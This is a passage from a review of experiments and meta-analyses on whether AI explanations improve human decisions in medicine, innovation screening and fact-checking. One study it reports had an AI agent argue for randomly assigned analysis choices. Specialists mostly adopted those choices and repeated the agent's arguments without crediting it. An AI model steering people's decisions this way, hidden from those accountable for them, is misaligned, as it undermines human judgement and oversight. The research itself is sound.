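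The doctors' confidence rose significantly only with written reasons (by 3.5 points) and heatmaps (by 2.8), neither of which improved accuracy more than the bare prediction did. But written reasons may have made confidence a better guide to accuracy. With them, more confident doctors tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI there was almost no relationship (0.08). The relationship held when the AI was wrong. Doctors whose confidence reflects their accuracy know better when to refer a patient to a specialist, a benefit that a score based on the diagnosis alone doesn't measure. Xu and colleagues suspect that doctors are wary of language models and so read their reasons more carefully, though they didn't test this.

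### Who should answer first

Half of the participants in each group judged the photographs before they saw the AI's answer, and half saw it from the start. Those who saw it from the start judged the photographs again after the AI's answer disappeared from the screen, so that everyone made two decisions.

Final accuracy was about the same whether participants or the AI went first. It differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for doctors, and both differences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, because more participants met the definition of "deferential" when the AI went first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise, 19 points, was among doctors who saw written reasons. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own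 department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to AI errors. But each of the eight groups had only about 19 doctors, so 19 points amounts to three or four people, and the measure does not reliably distinguish deference from ignorance.

Other evidence favours the opposite order. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which a computer's suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors formed a first hypothesis, but did little if they came later. In Campagner and colleagues' data, radiologists reading knee scans answered first and then kept most of their mistakes when the AI offered the right answer, which shows how later suggestions could have little effect.

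Answering first probably protects a person's initial judgment, whether it is right or wrong, so it should help most when people know things the AI doesn't. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to do better than their AI on photographs that showed atypical symptoms or something unexpected, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were faint. Answering first would do little for a doctor who is right in one case out of nine, because most of the judgments it protected would be wrong.

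### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. Philipp Spitzer, Daniel Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, averaging nearly 14 years of experience, to diagnose 20 patients each. For each patient, they read a short case history, looked at CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the others a short answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasons leading to a single diagnosis.

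Radiologists given the AI's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer. The short answer and the list improved accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points over no AI, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that detailed reasoning helps doctors judge whether the AI is right.

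One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 correctly concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread. When asked to list five diagnoses, it put a different kind of cancer first and left out melanoma.

The comparison is hard to interpret because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It diagnosed 80 per cent of patients correctly in the step-by-step group and 75 per cent in the short-answer group, a difference of one patient in 20. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses. If they would have diagnosed that additional patient correctly between 10 and 50 per cent of the time without GPT-4's correct answer, its better diagnoses account for between two and four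 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. The explanations could account for the rest, although the true difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of a better explanation from that of a better diagnosis. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still scored higher with step-by-step reasons than with the short answer (p = .016). When they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasons, 89.6 per cent with the short answer and 95.8 per cent with the list. The researchers point out that this second check excludes the patients for whom the format mattered most. That is a fair objection, but for those patients we can't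 tell whether radiologists did better because of the explanation or because of the diagnosis.

The radiologists' responses to mistakes don't fit the researchers' account very well either. If step-by-step reasons helped them judge the AI, they should have rejected more of the wrong diagnoses that came with such reasons. They accepted 30.4 per cent of those, compared with 25.0 to 30.6 per cent of the wrong diagnoses in short answers. They also accepted 94 per cent of right diagnoses that came with mistaken step-by-step reasons, slightly more than when the reasons were correct. People who were checking each step would presumably have rejected a few of these. The short answers averaged 63 words and often restated the facts of the case, so the experiment mostly compares shorter explanations with longer ones.

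Radiologists made the worst errors when they were given the list. In the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time. The right diagnosis was further down the list in three of these cases and missing in the other four. This counts against the idea, suggested by Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment, that comments on every option help people catch mistakes. The results may differ because a law-school question comes with four options, one of which is always right, while a doctor has to think of the options herself and may stop looking for others once she has a list of five.

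Radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer one. The experiment shows a useful improvement in doctors' diagnoses but no synergy, since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups it advised.

### Screening ideas for a health prize

Business school researchers tested written reasons on decisions where the right answer is less clear. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 volunteers to screen 48 real entries in a competition on access to health care and decide which should go on to the next round. Some criteria were factual, and others called for personal judgement. Screeners had no AI help, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with written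 reasons.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, showing its reasons made no difference to how often screeners agreed. On matters of judgement, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw reasons. Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks, and found that screeners who clicked more on a factual recommendation to fail were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown reasons. This may mean that checking exposed mistakes, or that screeners who already disagreed went looking for support.

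Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, then looked at the quality of the 3,002 decisions. Screeners made better decisions with the AI's recommendations than alone, whether or not the AI gave written reasons. The reasons made them follow the AI more but did not make their decisions any better. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a 2026 version of the paper reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Both versions found that reasons increased compliance without improving quality. It is less certain whether the reasons also cancelled out the benefit of the AI's advice, because a statistically significant improvement may be only slightly larger than an insignificant one.

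Written reasons mainly harmed good entries. Wright reports that they led people to accept more of GPT-4's recommendations to reject, including some for entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. Further judges will assess a weak entry that reaches the second round, but nobody looks again at a rejected one. The woman with the mole is in a similar position. If her app gives a false alarm, a dermatologist will check the mole, but if it falsely reassures her, the mole may go unchecked.

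In this study, though, a "wrong" decision is one that differs from the panel's opinion. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone. Four experts can be wrong about which early ideas will succeed, and a different four might have chosen differently. The result is better evidence about agreement with experts than about which projects would have improved health.

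### Why the studies disagree

Written reasons made people follow the AI more in both the mole and innovation experiments, but improved decisions on average only in the mole experiment. For yes-or-no decisions, following more of the AI's recommendations helps only if more than half of the extra ones followed are right. In the mole experiment, about four in five were right (4.0 out of 5.1). In the innovation experiment, the extra compliance brought no improvement, so only about half can have been right by the panel's standard.

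This can't be the whole explanation, because reasons didn't persuade everyone equally. Whether readers could check them seems to have mattered too. The innovation experiment is the most informative, since the same people used the same AI on both factual and subjective criteria. Reasons gave the AI no extra influence over whether an entry met a factual requirement, which people could look up, but did sway their judgments of whether an idea was promising, which they couldn't. The two kinds of criteria differ in other ways, and people may have had weaker opinions on the subjective ones. Still, the pattern matches the other experiments. A radiologist can check a reason that cites a liver mass, by finding it on the scan and knowing what it suggests, whereas a lay person can find the uneven border but doesn't know what to make of it.

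The effect of expertise is less clear. In the innovation experiment, written reasons swayed experts as much as volunteers. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which is weak evidence that they could judge a medical device well. The family doctors were medical professionals, but they could identify few of the diseases in the photographs, so they had little knowledge to compare the AI's reasons with. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* knew the subject much better, and explanations in their own professional terms did improve their diagnoses. Expertise probably helps more when it covers the specific question the AI is answering than when it covers only the general field.

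An experiment could test this by showing dermatologists, family doctors and lay people the same photographs and AI diagnoses, with and without explanations. It would need enough wrong diagnoses to see who rejects them. It would also have to keep the diagnosis for each photograph fixed while changing the explanation, as the mole experiment did but the radiology experiment did not.

### Expert decisions without a right answer

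Much professional work consists of choices that facts can't settle, and expertise may offer even less protection in making them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic studied 50 specialists in causal inference, which uses data to work out what a policy or treatment has caused. Each specialist analysed a data set with an AI agent that wrote code, and then recommended whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

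Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations just from knowing which options the agent had favoured. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

Both options were reasonable, so none of this counts as over-reliance. Someone with no strong preference loses nothing by taking a colleague's suggestion. The experiment had no group that saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the arguments persuaded people or people just went along with the suggestion. But a policy recommendation should depend on the evidence and the judgement of the person who signs it, and here it often depended on which option the agent had been randomly assigned to prefer.

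The specialists remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A manager who asked for an explanation would have heard sound reasons from a qualified person, but would probably not have learned that they came from the agent.

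## Pooled results of many studies

Experiments on AI explanations have produced conflicting results, and many are too small to be conclusive on their own. Researchers therefore use meta-analyses to estimate the average effect across many experiments. To combine results measured in different ways, such as correct diagnoses and errors in house price estimates, they convert each result to a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

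If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that a random member of the better group outscores a random member of the other group 64 per cent of the time. With an effect of 0.1, the figure is 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected with no effect.

### Explanations and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. There was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by an effect size of 0.23 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

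Explanations did not account for the differences between experiments. The average loss was 0.25 when people saw an explanation and 0.21 when they didn't. The gains over people alone were also nearly the same, at 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than if they had always followed it. On photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that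 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice on it. Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern in clinical data, with synergy only where doctors were at least as accurate as the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might now pay less attention to explanations. Their comparison is a weak basis for that advice, because experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and these differences could hide a real effect. The comparison also did not use prediction-only support as the baseline.

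### What explanations add to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used this baseline in an analysis of 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as recognising poisonous mushrooms or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52, but better than people who received AI advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). The two averages come from partly different studies, so we can't subtract one from the other, but most of the benefit evidently came from the AI's answer.

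If people's accuracy on a task typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of just under one point. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Almost no experiments on explanations are that large. Even if explanations always had this effect, small experiments would produce a mixture of gains, losses and null results, much like the one in the literature.

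Haag concludes instead that the value of explanations depends heavily on the circumstances. Chance could not account for about half of the variation between the 68 pooled results, which supports this view. But without the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15 per cent, while the average was still 0.10. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so this doesn't prove that the effect is uniform. Still, the data fit a tiny benefit in most settings, with a few exceptions, about as well as they fit a benefit that varies by task.

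The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The average gain over AI advice alone was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered (such as feature weights and heatmaps) and 0.07 for similar examples, while counterfactuals led to an average loss of 0.02. Only the 0.11 gain differs significantly from zero, but that isn't a good reason to choose feature weights. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be better than feature weights or much worse.

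Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it suits the task. For example, a counterfactual explanation might help a rejected borrower work out what to change, but be of little use to someone sorting loan applications quickly. This is plausible, but Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the analysis can't test it.

### How far flawed studies inflate the average

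Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result. The most common problem was too little detail about how researchers had assigned people to groups. Some researchers had also excluded participants after assigning them, which can bias the result even when the rule for excluding people seems sensible. For example, if explanations slow people down, dropping everyone who answers too quickly will remove more careless people from the group without explanations than from the group with them, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

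Of the 33 studies in the 27 articles, Haag rated 17 as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as having a high risk. The average effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15).

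The estimate hardly moved, so the loss of significance matters less than it might seem. The low figure for the most careful studies gives more reason to doubt that explanations help. The apparent steady rise with risk is less certain, since only four studies had a high risk and the intervals for the other two groups overlap almost completely. Haag describes the 0.11 as significant (p = 0.02), but its printed interval, −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero, so one of these figures must be wrong.

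The ratings were lenient in one respect. Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was that its researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance, because such plans are uncommon in this field. Without a plan, readers can't rule out that researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favourable one. However, a standard statistical test gave no sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished.

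The pooling itself has weaknesses. Often several of the 68 results came from one study, with the same task and AI, but Haag seems to have modeled them as independent evidence, which would make the intervals too narrow. For one article, Haag compared people who saw explanations in one experiment with people who saw only predictions in another, although they had not been randomly assigned to these groups. Some of the people counted as having only AI advice also saw a confidence score. If such scores help, explanations would look slightly less useful than they are.

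### Whether feedback makes explanations work

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 2024 data in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that experiments have made AI advice look worse than it is by giving people little chance to learn how to use it. In the typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Someone who never finds out which answers were right can't learn, for instance, that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanation cites a certain feature.

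Only about one in seven of the papers included outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues estimated average synergy with and without it, both overall and separately for experiments with and without explanations. A negative number means people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
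| Feedback | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among the results with explanations, the data favoured a model in which feedback matters over one in which it doesn't by 21 to 1. Among those without explanations, the data slightly favoured the model in which feedback doesn't matter. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. That conclusion is too firm for a re-analysis they themselves call "by no means definitive".

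Only 24 of the 370 effects combine explanations with feedback, and they come from at most five papers. The interval for them includes zero. Berger and colleagues count 172 effects with explanations, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues counted 142 in the same data. Berger and colleagues don't explain the difference of 30, which is larger than the group of 24 effects that combine explanations with feedback.

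None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the few that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. If they used tasks on which people were better than the AI, they would have shown more synergy even without feedback. Berger and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis with each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, including who was better alone, and the direction of the pattern did not change. But they added the factors one at a time, and five papers are too few to separate the effects of several differences.

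Feedback is associated with a rise in synergy of about 0.6 when people see explanations and about 0.1 when they don't. Berger and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, which is needed to show that feedback matters specifically for explanations. A rough calculation from their published intervals gives a difference of 0.5, with a range from about −0.1 to 1.1, so feedback could be equally useful without explanations.

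Even a clear result would not show what the explanations contributed, because people might have achieved the same synergy with feedback and predictions alone. Some experiments have tested this by giving everyone feedback but only some people explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues did this in one of the five papers, and according to Haag's summary, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues, in another of the five, and more recently Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback and found no clear gain in accuracy from explanations.

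Feedback may well help people use AI advice, whether or not it helps them use explanations. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from. They note that most papers average over all decisions, including early ones made before people could have learned much, so the benefit of feedback may be larger than their estimate. But synergy requires people to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong, which is harder. Experiments that assign feedback at random provide a better test of its effect.

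### What the averages conceal

In the 2024 data, 140 of the 315 effects on accuracy in decision tasks (44 per cent) were positive, so an average loss of 0.23 doesn't mean that most people who work with AI do worse because of it. The average is also of little use for predicting whether a particular app would help a particular group of users.

Overall accuracy also combines what people gain when the AI is right with what they lose when it is wrong. For example, a meta-analysis of accuracy would record the net gain from written reasons in Xu and colleagues' mole experiment, but not the extra harm those reasons did when the AI was wrong. Pooling agreement and recovery rates separately would avoid this problem, but none of these analyses does so. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is, and note that it can make sense to keep people involved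 if they prevent rare but terrible mistakes, even when their involvement lowers average accuracy.

The pooled results also lack measures of trust and understanding. Haag did not pool results on whether people's trust matched the AI's reliability, how confident they were, how long they took or what they learned. Many studies did not report trust at all. Haag also left out experiments in which people predicted the AI's output, and experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, to help with later decisions. These exclusions made the remaining studies easier to compare but removed much of the evidence on tested understanding and learning. The pooled results therefore can't show whether the explanations that most increase felt understanding also improve decisions.

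### Older systems and current language models

Most of this evidence concerns old AI systems. All of Haag's articles date from 2020 to 2024, and their explanations are mainly highlighted words, heatmaps, similar cases and feature weights rather than the fluent reasons a chatbot writes. The 2024 data end in June 2023, and Berger and colleagues use the same data. For 65 of the 370 effects, researchers simulated the AI's answers instead of using a working system.

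Synergy showed signs of improving within those years, averaging −0.56 in papers from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, and the improvement has not continued. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 effects where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The loss therefore also occurs with newer AI, though these figures don't show that collaboration has become worse, because the tasks and participants have changed along with the AI.

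In the new data, AI systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), an association not found in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, but this result would remain significant after a correction for about 25 tests. A bigger problem is that a comparison with people working alone doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Chatbots that gave explanations may also have been more capable or helped with different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues report no corresponding result for synergy.

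AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis. An AI from another company checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but the figures from up to about 10 per cent of papers could still be wrong. The researchers' own checks were similarly small. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some disappointing results went unpublished.

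None of these analyses compares a language model's answer with the same answer plus its written reasons. For that comparison, we have to rely on individual experiments, such as those with law-school questions and moles, and most are far too small to detect an effect of 0.09.

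## Experiments on explanation designs

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer improves decisions very little on average, but a few designs could still work well. A good design would raise the recovery rate without lowering the agreement rate, rather than just persuade people to follow the AI more often. It also has to suit people without technical knowledge, and they have to look at it.

### Whether people read explanations

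In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that many participants don't read the explanations they receive, although researchers often assume they do. Participants in their student-support task answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. To catch inattentive ones, the team hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that was clearly wrong. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it and thought it was a mistake, but in 45 per cent of all decisions people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

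This wasn't simple carelessness. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 67 per cent of the time, presumably because people were slower on harder cases. People also spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with their first answer, and it agreed with everyone who saw the hidden instruction. It is reasonable not to study the reasons for something you already believe, but it means that explanations offer little protection when a person and an AI make the same mistake.

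In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Written explanations made them switch more often, especially if they had no experience of AI. That group switched to 77 per cent of right answers and 73 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 51 and 37 per cent for people with experience. Spillner and colleagues compared the two groups only by eye, but the figures suggest that written explanations persuaded inexperienced people without helping them judge whether the AI was right.

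People also turn down explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants decided how to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower a low risk and the other a high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose an explanation.

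Chan paid some participants more if the borrower repaid the loan. These participants were more eager than the others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew that race and gender might come up. The difference in avoidance almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic facts with arbitrary ones, so these participants seem to have been avoiding signs of discrimination rather than the effort of reading.

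A second experiment had no conflict between profit and fairness. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether a two-year gap in a borrower's employment was the reason for a high-risk rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants who found out that the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap would now know not to trust the rating. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent. Chan's participants had the prior knowledge that Chen and colleagues' proof requires, but without guidance they didn't see what the explanation could add to it.

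### Making answers easier to check

People skip a check when it seems to take more effort than it is worth, so an explanation that makes checking easier should reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route as a coloured line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

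On small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly quick. In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easy to check than when it was a list of directions such as "left, up, right". It also fell when correct answers earned more money.

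Solving a maze takes no special knowledge, so these results are encouraging for lay people. But every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw, such as a line through a wall, that proved the answer wrong, and few real explanations do. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A mole's even border, for instance, doesn't rule out melanoma.

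Factual questions are easier because people can look up the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people two-option questions that most people get wrong, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (echidnas also lay eggs). A supposed AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Sometimes its answer came with an explanation by ChatGPT, links to three sources, or both.

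| What people saw | Agreement rate (per cent) | Recovery rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources, with or without an explanation, made people more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely to when it was wrong, which most designs fail to do. At these rates, people do better with sources alone if the AI is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, and with both sources and an explanation if it is right more often. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would score about 74 per cent with both and 69 per cent with sources alone, much worse than the 90 per cent they would score by accepting every answer.

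Most people gained little from the sources because they didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source recovered from the error 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5 per cent for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may arise because more careful participants were more likely to open a source. Even after opening a source, people kept the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. An assistant that cites pages which don't exist, or don't support its answer, would presumably help less and might do harm by looking trustworthy.

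Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People rejected the wrong answer 30.3 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7 per cent when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight such contradictions. This may be worth trying, since about 70 per cent of people accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction. But the evidence comes from only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. A better model would also contradict itself less often while still making mistakes.

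More people look at evidence if it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people without expertise in fact-checking saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could click to open two pieces of evidence. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The AI rated this false. According to the original quotation behind the claim, which was included in the evidence, a well-placed windmill could produce that much energy in three years or less.

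About 64 per cent of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim. Participants used 73 per cent of the AI's right verdicts and 36 per cent of its wrong ones, so they told the two apart far better than participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so there is no group without it for comparison. The claims may instead have been easier to judge. Participants who rejected a wrong verdict were also only deciding that more research was needed, so they had not fully corrected the AI's error.

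The researchers showed one group reasons for the AI's verdict, another group reasons for its uncertainty, and a third only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. The three groups used between 71 and 76 per cent of right verdicts and between 32 and 39 per cent of wrong ones, and these differences could be due to chance. Each group made only about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, too few to rule out a difference of 5 points. However, only 55 and 57 per cent of people in the two groups given explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83 per cent in the group without them. An explanation can therefore reduce checking even when the evidence is one click away.

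### Showing how uncertain the AI is

An easier way to help people find errors is to tell them when an answer is doubtful. Language models often have some information about this that their explanations don't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, then showed people its answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate.

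Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This should suit lay people, who can understand "I am not sure" without knowing statistics. But the experiment measured what people believed about the answers, which may not match how they would use them. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of confidence, and the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them. In everyday use, a model may be confident about nearly everything, so the wording would seldom change.

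The models in that study are now old, and a newer experiment on decisions is less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 graduates without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four right. Everyone saw the same text and could open links or search the web. Three of the four groups also saw the model's uncertainty about either the whole answer, each step of its argument or each word, with doubtful words shaded red.

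| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement rate (per cent) | Recovery rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 48 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 45 |
| Each step | 82 | 48 |
| Each word | 89 | 43 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words made people follow the model more, although it was meant to show where the model might be wrong. This is possibly because when only a few words are red, the rest of the answer looks certain. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to truth, because a model can split probability between two words that mean the same thing, or give high probability to every word of a false statement.

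People who saw the uncertainty of each step opened fewer links, ran fewer web searches and were less confident in their own answers, but they were about as accurate as people who saw no uncertainty. The checking they skipped may not have helped them anyway, since the researchers had picked questions that search engines can't easily answer. With questions that people could look up, checking less might have made them less accurate.

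Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for which the model's uncertainty was a good guide. Models like this one are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the uncertainty display may have given participants little useful information. A display can be no more useful than the uncertainty estimate it is based on, however detailed it is. The more informative confidence scores in Li and Steyvers' experiment improved accuracy, though participants also received feedback after each trial.

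### Explaining where the AI fails

A warning about a system's limits gives people a reason to doubt some of its answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 418 adults chosen to represent the British population, using a task similar to that of the woman with the mole. Each participant saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with the system's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a heatmap.

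Before starting, one group saw no examples of predictions. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result for the same mole. Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

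It made no difference whether the examples were encouraging or discouraging. The warning about altered photographs somewhat affected people's ratings of individual predictions, but not their answers to a general questionnaire about trust. Together, the five introductions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people's ratings were from the system's actual performance. The set of 15 photographs each person saw explained about ten times as much, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were.

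Differences in calibration between the sets don't show that people noticed how good the predictions were. If everybody rated their trust at 70 out of 100 whatever they saw, people whose set contained 70 per cent right predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50 per cent would be 20 points out. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed anything. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, so people responded to the quality of the predictions slightly at most.

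Participants weren't asked whether they would see a doctor, so the experiment can't be used to calculate agreement or recovery rates. The results do suggest that a general warning is a weak safeguard. People who know that blurred photographs can mislead the system can take sharper ones, but that knowledge is less useful for deciding which of 15 sharp photographs the system has misread.

### Showing where AI assessments disagree

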